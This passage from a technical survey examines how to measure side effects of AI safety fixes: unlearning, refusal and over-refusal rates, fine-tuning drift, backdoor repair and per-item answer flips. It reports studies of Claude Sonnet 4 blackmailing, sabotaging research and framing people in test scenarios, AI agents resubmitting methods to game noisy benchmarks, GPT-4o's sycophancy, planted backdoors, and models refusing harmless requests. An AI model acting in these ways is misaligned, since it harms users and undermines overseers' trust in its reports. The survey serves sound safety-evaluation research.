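As the circuit-breaking experiment showed, a low score on the forget set doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Further training can bring suppressed knowledge back, even when the new text contains none of the answers. Hu and colleagues continued training a model that had unlearned Harry Potter. The overlap between its answers and the original model's rose from 0.29 to 0.49 after training on text about the character, and to 0.35 after text about wizards and magic in general. Meaningless filler text had almost no effect on this model. The measure counts shared words, so some of the gain may come from vocabulary in the new text. Yoon and colleagues add that supposedly forgotten information can reappear when a developer compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely.

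Examining a model's activations also can't prove that it has forgotten something. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from the unlearned model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that their method hadn't merely hidden the knowledge. Yet the RMU model in Peleg and colleagues' experiment revealed all 25 facts about the disaster. The experiments used different models and topics, so they don't contradict each other, but when one method fails to find knowledge in a model, another may still find it.

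An unlearning method that makes the model react to certain words can cause both suppression and collateral damage. The model may still reveal the knowledge when a question avoids those words, and it may fail harmless questions that contain them. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter repeats first in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered "L", but after unlearning with the older dataset, it gave a wrong answer or gibberish with every method except JensUn++.

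### Predicting the damage before unlearning

All these tests find damage after the developer has changed the model. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict this damage from the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They then unlearned each set separately, using two models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and three methods.

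They measured the impact in three layers: the forget set itself, other passages on the same topic, and passages on other topics. The main measure was perplexity after unlearning divided by perplexity before. As a check, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages for one combination, gradient ascent on Llama:

| Knowledge tested | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
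|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The damage was smaller for more distant knowledge but didn't disappear. The average perplexity ratios followed the same order for every combination of model and method. Accuracy fell by only about 9 points on the material the model was supposed to forget, but it also fell by almost 3 points on unrelated topics.

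Su and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict how much damage would spread from a forget set f to another set of passages e:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on e) / log(perplexity ratio on f)

A value of 0 means that e was not damaged, and 1 means that it was damaged as much as the forget set. Using the average ratios in the table, the value is about 0.78 for the same topic and 0.52 for other topics. The predictors used 80 features, all available before unlearning, such as passage length and the similarity between the two sets. The most informative feature was the distance between the centres of the two sets in a space where passages with similar meanings are close together.

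To test the predictions, Su and colleagues trained on eight topics and predicted the ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had been left out once. They kept the tenth topic for a final test. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ρ that the best of three predictors explained:

| Unlearning method | Llama, nine topics | Llama, final topic | Qwen, nine topics | Qwen, final topic |
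|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

These results are promising but somewhat optimistic, because nobody would know in advance which predictor would do best. For gradient ascent on Qwen, R² on the final topic ranged from 0.26 to 0.75 depending on the predictor. NPO and UNDIAL changed the models very little, with average perplexity ratios of 1.05 to 1.65 on the forget set. When that ratio is close to 1, the denominator of ρ is close to zero, so small errors can change ρ greatly.

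Su and colleagues recommend the tool for ranking forget sets by risk, not for predicting exact damage, but their evidence on ranking is inconsistent. They report rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models. A separate comparison on Llama with the same leave-one-topic-out procedure gives only 0.54 and 0.59.

The predictor also has to be trained on results from earlier unlearning runs, and Su and colleagues used 90 for each combination of model and method. This could be worthwhile for a developer who handles many deletion requests, but probably not for one who needs a single safety fix. The predictor only covers passages the evaluator supplies, so it can't predict damage to knowledge that nobody thought to include.

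## Safety fine-tuning: refusals, over-refusals and lost abilities

A request for help with something dangerous has no single right reply, unlike a question about an invented author, which an evaluator can check automatically. If someone asks a chatbot how to pick a lock, it might refuse, explain how locks work without giving instructions, or ask what the person is trying to do, and reasonable people would disagree about which is best. Evaluators of safety fine-tuning therefore usually measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones (over-refusal), and how well it does on ordinary ability tests.

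Simple rules for counting refusals can miss some. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. When one of them labelled 240 replies by hand, the rule agreed with 92% of the labels but slightly undercounted refusals. An earlier version of the rule missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which one of the models used.

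### Why the two refusal rates belong together

Dhoka and colleagues removed blocks of layers from four small language models to make them cheaper to run, then trained the models briefly to restore the abilities they had lost. The goal was compression rather than safety, but the case is useful because the evaluator can still compare each repaired model with the original.

The refusal test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, like "Where can I shoot a good photo?" The balanced score averages the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before pruning and after recovery with data chosen in two different ways. The 68% is calculated from the other published figures.

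| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unpruned | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| Recovered, data chosen from short trial runs | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Recovered, data in proportion to the damage | about 68% | 9% | 80% |
| Any model that refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The model in the second row kept 99% of the original's safety by the balanced score, although it helped with half of the harmful requests and the original helped with 3%. An evaluator would judge it a serious failure from the harmful prompts alone and a great success from the harmless prompts alone.

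Which model is better depends on who uses it. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 dangerous-sounding requests, of which 100 are really harmful. At these rates, the original would answer 3 harmful requests and refuse 459 harmless ones, while the recovered model would answer 50 harmful requests and refuse 54 harmless ones. The original is preferable only if answering a harmful request is at least about nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That is easier to believe for requests about weapons than for requests about petty rule-breaking.

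The original model is also a poor standard to restore because it refuses harmless requests. A third recovery method divided the training data evenly among the abilities, including the original model's replies to harmful and harmless requests. After the longest training, the recovered model had copied this fault and still refused 52% of the harmless prompts.

### The same recipe can give different scores

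Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and many safety fixes aim to prevent or repair this. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual measurements were reliable enough to compare such fixes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, repeating each run with five random seeds and saving a copy after each of five passes through the data. Together with a control experiment, this gave 150 fine-tuned models.

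They then gave the models the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and another language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. The largest difference between seeds was for a Llama model after four passes through one dataset, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A developer who trained one model with a fix and one without could therefore see a nine-point improvement even if the fix did nothing.

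Some of the variation comes from the test itself. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's replies are. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, the score varied enough to affect how a researcher might interpret it, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have found the opposite. The same change had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Published benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

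Every combination of model and dataset became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning, whatever the seed, so the main finding held despite this noise. Repeated runs matter most when the effect is small, and the side effects of a good fix should be small.

As a control, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones from the original Llama model, then fine-tuned that model on its own answers. Harmfulness rose much less, and after one pass through one of the datasets it fell. So most of the increase came from the human-written answers, not from fine-tuning itself. A developer could use the same control to find out whether a side effect comes from the safety examples or from the training procedure.

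### The benchmark and the judge can change the verdict

Several of the same researchers later varied the benchmark and the judge. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets, with four settings for each combination. They combined 1,840 harmful requests from four collections. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each reply was harmful, and SORRY-Bench's judge determined whether it complied with the request.

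Whether one model appeared safer after fine-tuning depended on the benchmark. After training on the maths problems in GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful replies much less often than before on SORRY-Bench, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 clearly harmful requests.

The two judges also disagreed about the direction of change. While a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was being trained on general instructions, its harmfulness often fell even as its compliance rose. Both judges may be right, because a model can comply with a bad request harmlessly. In one example from Fraser and colleagues, a Llama model fulfilled a request for hate speech with essentially harmless text. An evaluator should decide in advance whether the fix is meant to produce refusals or to prevent harm, and choose the judge accordingly.

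A more serious problem arises when the model stops writing sensible replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter. A Qwen model trained this way began to answer harmful requests with single letters too, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. A single letter gives no harmful help, so these labels wrongly counted a loss of ability as a loss of safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the replies, since very high values can reveal this failure.

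They also tested SafeLoRA, a method for restoring refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. It compares a model's weights before and after safety training and treats the difference as the direction of safety. If the changes from fine-tuning point too far away from that direction, SafeLoRA projects them onto it. The table compares the most accurate version of each model with and without SafeLoRA. The figure for harmful replies is the share of replies that Llama Guard flagged.

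| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Harmful replies, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful replies, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-8B, science problems | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-8B, science problems | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-4B, ARC | 86.9% | 85.9% | 48.7% | 5.8% |

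In the second and fourth rows, SafeLoRA made the model both less accurate and less safe. A paper that reported only the first row would present it as an effective fix with little loss of accuracy. The last row shows the largest apparent improvement, but it involves the same model and task that produced the single-letter replies, so some of the improvement may come from SafeLoRA making the replies coherent enough for Llama Guard to judge.

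The result also depends on which version of a fix is chosen. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, choosing the safest SafeLoRA version instead of the most accurate one reduced harmful replies from 3.2% to 2.5%, but it also reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 49.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the safest version using the same harmful requests that produced the 2.5% figure, so that figure is probably a little low.

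### SafeTune: one evaluation for many fixes

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, try to make fixes comparable by putting them through the same tests. Their software library, SafeTune, includes fixes that edit the weights directly, constrain fine-tuning, unlearn harmful behaviour, or adjust the model's internal signals while it runs. For each model, it reports:

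- the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests,
- the over-refusal rate on a separate set of harmless but alarming prompts,
- ability scores, including IFEval (a test of following precise instructions), perplexity on ordinary text, and usually a test from the field the developer fine-tuned the model for.

If over-refusal is left out of the average, a model can't get a higher safety score by refusing harmless prompts. But a very high average is still hard to interpret. In one experiment, fine-tuning on computer code cut a small Llama model's average refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%, and the unlearning method NPO then raised it to 99.1%, far above the original rate. The refusal rate alone can't show whether NPO restored the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones or made it refuse indiscriminately.

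Seth and colleagues fine-tuned models for 16 combinations of model and subject, and the average refusal rate fell in 15. Results also differed widely between benchmarks. A Llama model fine-tuned on medical text refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% in AdvBench.

The ability tests showed that a fix called SCRUB reduced a model's GSM8K score to zero, a failure that refusal rates would have missed. A model trained with a method that constrains fine-tuning scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K than the model with weakened refusals. All these results come from single runs, so small differences between fixes mean little.

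One of their case studies shows why a developer also needs tests specific to the product. They fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions and then tried to repair its refusals, first by editing its weights and then by also steering its internal signals:

| Stage | General harmful requests refused | Unfair-lending requests refused | Replies that cite attributes such as sex or religion | Quality of loan decisions |
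|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Repaired | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Repaired and steered | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

The general refusal rate fell by only four points after fine-tuning, and after the repairs it was higher than before fine-tuning. But the repaired model cited protected attributes more often than the original did. The lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had only 24 prompts. If so, the fall from 8.3% to zero was only two replies. The rise in biased replies, from about 16 to 23, is stronger evidence of damage.

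Whether a fix works can also depend on its strength. One weight edit to a medical assistant was meant to restore refusals without affecting medical ability. At full strength, it cut refusals to 13.5% and accuracy on medical exam questions to 20.7%. At a fifth of that strength, it raised HarmBench refusals from 57.5% to 72.0% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 50.0%.

### Safety patches made from a learned prefix

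*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a learned prefix to the start of every input. The prefix is 50 artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any words. The method requires a safer reference model, but that model only has to be better on the fault being fixed and can come from a different developer.

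If π_S is the safer model's distribution over the next token, π is the faulty model's, x is a prompt and P is the prefix, the ideal prefix minimises the average of

KL(π_S(· | x) ‖ π(· | P, x))

This makes the faulty model with the prefix behave as much as possible like the safer model without it. In practice, the developer may have only the safer model's text, not its probabilities. Arif and colleagues therefore train the prefix in two stages. They first train it to make the faulty model reproduce the safer model's replies, and then to make those replies more likely than the faulty model's own. For the second stage, they keep only pairs of replies in which the safer model's reply is acceptable and clearly better.

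They tracked side effects with perplexity, a measure of repetition, and MMLU. These are the results for prefixes that reduce toxic language, where the toxic rate covers prompts chosen to provoke it:

| Model | Toxic rate before | Toxic rate after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 8.8 | 10.8 | 45.7% | 45.1% |
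| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 8.2 | 13.9 | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 8.9 | 13.0 | 49.4% | 44.0% |

The prefix barely changed MMLU scores on the Llama models. On Aya-23, it almost eliminated toxic replies but lowered MMLU by 5.4 points. A separate breakdown by subject puts Aya's overall loss at 7.2 points, from 50.8% to 43.6%, and shows accuracy on computer security falling from 66% to 52%. Ranking the damage by perplexity would have given a different order, because perplexity rose most on Llama-3, where MMLU was almost unaffected.

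None of these measures would detect over-refusal. Arif and colleagues also trained prefixes to make models refuse harmful requests, and the success rate of three kinds of attack fell from 100% to zero on all three models they tested. A model that refused every request would also reduce attack success to zero, and MMLU contains few questions that might provoke a needless refusal.

Fixes can also interfere with each other. On Llama-2, a prefix against toxicity made gender bias slightly worse. A prefix against gender bias appeared to eliminate toxicity, but the replies had become so repetitive that Arif and colleagues don't count this as an improvement. Averaging the two prefixes brought the toxic rate back to 100%. Training one prefix against toxicity and then against gender bias worked better, but the second stage still raised the toxic rate from 43% to 58%. A developer who releases several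 fixes therefore has to retest the earlier ones after each new fix.

### Tests that the developer did not train on

As the blackmail training showed, a fix can also do well on a test because its training data resembled the test. To compare that training with alternatives, Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different data:

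| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, keeping only replies without misbehaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models scored the same on the test, but the one trained on advice did better on a separate automated audit of overall misbehaviour. In its training data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Because this is very different from the test, a good test score is better evidence that training changed the model's general behaviour than it would be if the two were similar. Like the test, the audit covers only a finite list of problems, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out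 harmful behaviour that none of their evaluations detect.

The risk of fitting the test grows when a developer tries many fixes and keeps the best. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for a typical fault. For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

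closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. The mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. They didn't use the Petri results to select anything, so those results are the cleanest evidence that the fixes generalised.

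For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the Petri results improved in almost every case. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Some agents also resubmitted the same method, hoping that the random variation Fraser and colleagues measured would give it a higher score. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for this and other kinds of cheating.

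Their check for side effects was much less demanding. They tested each model on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, and rejected a method if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 400 questions and an accuracy of about 50%, a model could lose nine points and still pass. With fewer questions, it could lose even more. None of the three tests is designed to detect over-refusal, which is an obvious risk when the fault being fixed is compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests).

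### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update was meant to improve one kind of behaviour but made another worse, a problem that safety fixes can also cause.

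OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

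The company had run several kinds of test before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new model |
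| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | – | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the expert testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

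The user trial was a particularly poor way to detect sycophancy. It compared the new model with the old one, as a regression test should, but it used users' approval to judge which was better. People often like replies that agree with them, so sycophancy could raise a model's score. A larger trial would have measured the same preference more precisely without correcting for it.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI couldn't tell in advance from the old version that the new one was worse, but keeping the old version let it reverse the mistake quickly.

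OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to treating problems in areas such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It acknowledged its tests would still not catch everything.

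Anthropic described its own process a year later. Kutasov and colleagues write that the company looks for the cause of a behavioural problem, tests possible fixes against an evaluation kept separate from training, and applies the best ones to a large training run. During that run, staff watch for the expected improvement and for "unexpected generalization". They therefore check for side effects as well as whether the fix works, but Kutasov and colleagues don't specify how much other behaviour may worsen before Anthropic would reject a fix.

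## How averages hide damage

Most checks for collateral damage compare a single average, such as accuracy on MMLU, before and after the fix. That average can stay almost the same while the model gets much worse in one area, as Zephyr-7B did in virology after unlearning with RMU.

### Dilution and compensation

Suppose a test has N items in C classes, which could be kinds of animal or academic subjects. Class c has n_c items, so its share of the test is w_c = n_c/N. Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, weighted by these shares. If R_c is the change in accuracy on class c, the change in overall accuracy is therefore

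ΔA = Σ w_c R_c

Now let G_c be the gain on a class that improved and D_c the loss on a class that got worse, with each equal to zero otherwise. Then

ΔA = Σ w_c G_c − Σ w_c D_c

An evaluator who knows only ΔA can't work out either sum, and there are two ways for a large loss to disappear.

One way averages hide damage is by dilution. If one of C equally large classes loses d points and nothing else changes, the average falls by d/C. A 50-point loss lowers the average by 5 points in a test with 10 classes, but by only half a point in a test with 100. Adding subjects to a benchmark therefore makes damage to any one of them harder to see in the average.

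Averages also hide damage when gains in some classes offset a loss in another. If five of the other 99 classes each gain 10 points, they cancel the 50-point loss, and the average is the same as if the fix had changed nothing.

### Hidden losses after backdoor repair

A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a model, often by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose.

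Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, tested how well repairs preserve accuracy on each class. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small images in 10 and 100 classes) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). They planted backdoors with three attacks. BadNet adds a white square to the image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and Input-Aware generates a different trigger for each image. They then ran each of six repair methods three times, using a trusted 5% of the training data.

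Each method produced several candidate models, for example after different amounts of training. Song and colleagues considered only candidates in which the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time, and picked the one with the highest overall accuracy. They compared it with the unrepaired model class by class only after making this choice, so the results show what a conventional evaluation would have missed.

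Two measures summarise the losses D_c. Worst-class loss is the largest of them, and tail loss is the average over the worst-hit 20% of classes, which shows whether the damage is isolated. Suppose a test has 20 classes, and a repair lowers the score on one class by 30 points and leaves the rest unchanged. Worst-class loss is 30, and tail loss, averaged over the four worst-hit classes, is 7.5. If the four largest losses were 30, 28, 26 and 24 points, worst-class loss would still be 30, but tail loss would be 27.

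These are some of their results, averaged over the repeated repairs. All changes and losses are in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack | Repair method | Attack success after repair | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | Fine-tuning | 9.8% | +0.93 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | Fine-tuning | 9.0% | +1.98 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | D3 (pushes weights away from their backdoored values) | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
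| CIFAR-100, BadNet | ANP (removes neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances) | 5.7% | −1.91 | 12.4 | 52.0 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware | I-BAU (unlearns simulated triggers) | 0.9% | +0.69 | 6.6 | 25.2 |

The D3 repair looks nearly perfect by the usual measures, because it cut the attack's success rate from 86% to almost zero and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points. But the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy in every repetition. Gains in other classes hid this loss. The 20 worst-hit classes together lowered overall accuracy by 2.2 points, so the other classes must have raised it by at least 2.9 points.

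In the ANP case, the average hid the damage mainly by diluting it. One class lost 52 points, which accounted for only 0.52 points of the 1.91-point fall in the average.

Giving every class equal weight doesn't solve the problem. The CIFAR test sets have classes of equal size, so the ordinary average already weights them equally. On GTSRB, where class sizes differ, the I-BAU repair in the table still raised the equally weighted average by 0.14 points.

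An evaluator who watched only the class that seems most likely to suffer, the one the attacker wanted the model to choose, would often miss the worst damage. This target class was the one that lost 52 points, but in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, it was not the worst-hit class in any repetition.

The classes that one method damages most are also a poor guide to those that another will damage most. For each pair of methods, Song and colleagues compared the lists of worst-hit classes and divided the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median overlap was 0.22, ranging from 0.04 to 0.75. Two lists of 20 classes with an overlap of 0.22 share about seven classes, while two lists of 20 drawn at random from 100 classes would share about four. No fixed list of classes to monitor would have covered the damage from all six methods.

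### Chance also produces a worst class

Worst-class loss can also be misleading when each class has few test items, because some class always comes last and may do so by chance.

CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair does no real harm to any class, but each image has a 5% chance of going from right to wrong and a 5% chance of going from wrong to right. The change in a class's accuracy then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.10) ≈ 3.2 points. The class with the largest drop among the 100 will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so it will seem to have lost about 8 points. Tail loss will be about 4.4 points, although the true loss is zero.

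By this standard, chance could account for much of the 9-point loss after fine-tuning in the table, but not plausibly for the losses of 25 or 52 points on CIFAR-100. Even if 30% of the images had switched between right and wrong, the worst loss from chance alone would typically be about 14 points. Song and colleagues don't correct for this effect, and averaging over three repetitions doesn't remove it, because chance inflates the maximum in each one. They also point out that tail loss stayed positive in every GTSRB test, but this is weak evidence of damage, since tail loss can't be negative and noise alone makes it positive.

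The same problem arises when researchers measure whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six summary measures they tried, including the gap between the best and worst groups, overstated the true differences on average. The error grew with the number of groups, and it appeared even when the model was equally accurate for every group.

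Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, didn't help. When the groups were truly equal, the usual 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value in 1,000 simulations. Lum and colleagues fix this for the variance by subtracting the part that sampling noise explains:

corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance

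If the class changes after a repair had a variance of 30 squared points and sampling noise accounted for 10, the corrected variance would be 20, so the real changes would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Intervals for this estimate need a further correction because resampling adds noise too. With that correction, the intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of simulations.

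This correction shows how unevenly a fix affected the classes, but not how much the worst one lost. For that, an evaluator has several options:

- **Use more items.** With 1,000 images per class, the 8-point loss in the example would shrink to about 2.5 points.
- **Split the test set.** The evaluator finds the worst class with one half of the images and measures its loss on the other half. Bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second.
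- **Shuffle the classes.** The evaluator keeps each image's results before and after the fix, reassigns the images to classes at random, and recalculates the worst-class loss thousands of times. This shows how large it would be if the damage were spread evenly.
- **Choose the group in advance.** A group that the evaluator picks before seeing the results has no special reason to be unlucky.

In unlearning, a natural choice for such a group is whatever resembles the forgotten material, because damage often falls there. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) describes image classifiers that had to forget the handwritten digit 9. Compared with a retrained model, they lost more accuracy on digits that the network represents as similar to a 9. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) builds a test set by finding the closest match to each forgotten image among images of the same class that the model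 should still recognise. But the results for the target class show that a sensible guess about where damage will fall can be wrong, so a group chosen in advance can't replace a search through all the classes.

### Counting single answers

Losses and gains can also cancel within a class, so the most detailed comparison looks at each item separately. If an answer is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, fine-tuned Llama 1 and its successor Llama 2 in the same way on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. Their published figures imply this table:

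| | Llama 2 right | Llama 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 1 right** | 62.47% | 10.27% | 72.74% |
| **Llama 1 wrong** | 10.44% | 16.82% | 27.26% |
| **Total** | 72.91% | 27.09% | 100% |

The new model got one in ten questions wrong that the old one had got right. Overall accuracy still rose by 0.17 points, so these errors didn't show in the average.

An item that goes from right to wrong is a negative flip, and one that goes from wrong to right is a positive flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the negative flip rate, the number of negative flips divided by the number of test items. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. The sum of the two rates is churn, which determines how many test items an evaluator needs.

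*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides only by the number of items that the old model got right, as does the backward compatibility measure from You and colleagues. This raises the rate in the Llama example from 10.27% to 14.1%. The gap is larger for weaker models, so an evaluator should always state the denominator.

Flips are common even when nobody has tried to change a model's behaviour. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if flips in the two directions were equally common. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) found that changing only the random seed for fine-tuning language models caused negative flip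 rates of 2.3% to 4.2% on four tasks. Moving to a larger model raised accuracy on one of these tasks by 0.35 points but caused 2.82% negative flips, about eight times the gain.

To compare models with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate they would expect if the two models made mistakes independently:

relative rate = negative flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

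For two smaller classifiers with error rates of about 30%, the expected flip rate was 21.1% and the actual rate was 6.4%, giving a relative rate of 30%. When Yan and colleagues trained the new classifier to imitate the old one, mainly where the old one was right, the relative rate fell to 11% and the error rate hardly changed. A safety fix usually starts from the old model's weights, so it should cause fewer flips than retraining from a different random start.

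But even a little fine-tuning can cause flips that the average hides. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 points. In another experiment, a smaller Qwen model lost only 2 points of average accuracy on these tasks, but about 10% of its previously correct answers became wrong.

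Predicting which items will flip would help evaluators. Sheng and Lu tried this for six updates of open language models. On multiple-choice questions, flips were concentrated among answers the old model had given with low confidence, but this pattern was weaker for maths and weaker still for code. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which is unattractive after a safety fix because the old model still has the fault.

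### When a flip is harmless

Some negative flips are not losses. In unlearning, negative flips on the forget set are the purpose of the fix, so the evaluator has to leave them out of the count. A flip can also come from a mistake in the answer key or a lucky guess. A model that guesses at random among four options both before and after the fix has a 19% chance of being right before and wrong after.

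Random replies can also produce negative flips. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, there is a 25% chance that it will answer correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, even though the model hasn't changed. Sheng and Lu avoid this by setting the temperature to zero, but users often get replies at higher temperatures. An evaluator can instead ask each question many times and compare how often the two models are right.

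How much harm a flip does also depends on what replaces the right answer. "I don't know" is usually less harmful than a confident mistake, but someone who used to get the right answer is still worse off. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) therefore uses the negative flip rate to limit how many right answers a model may lose when it learns to abstain on unanswerable questions.

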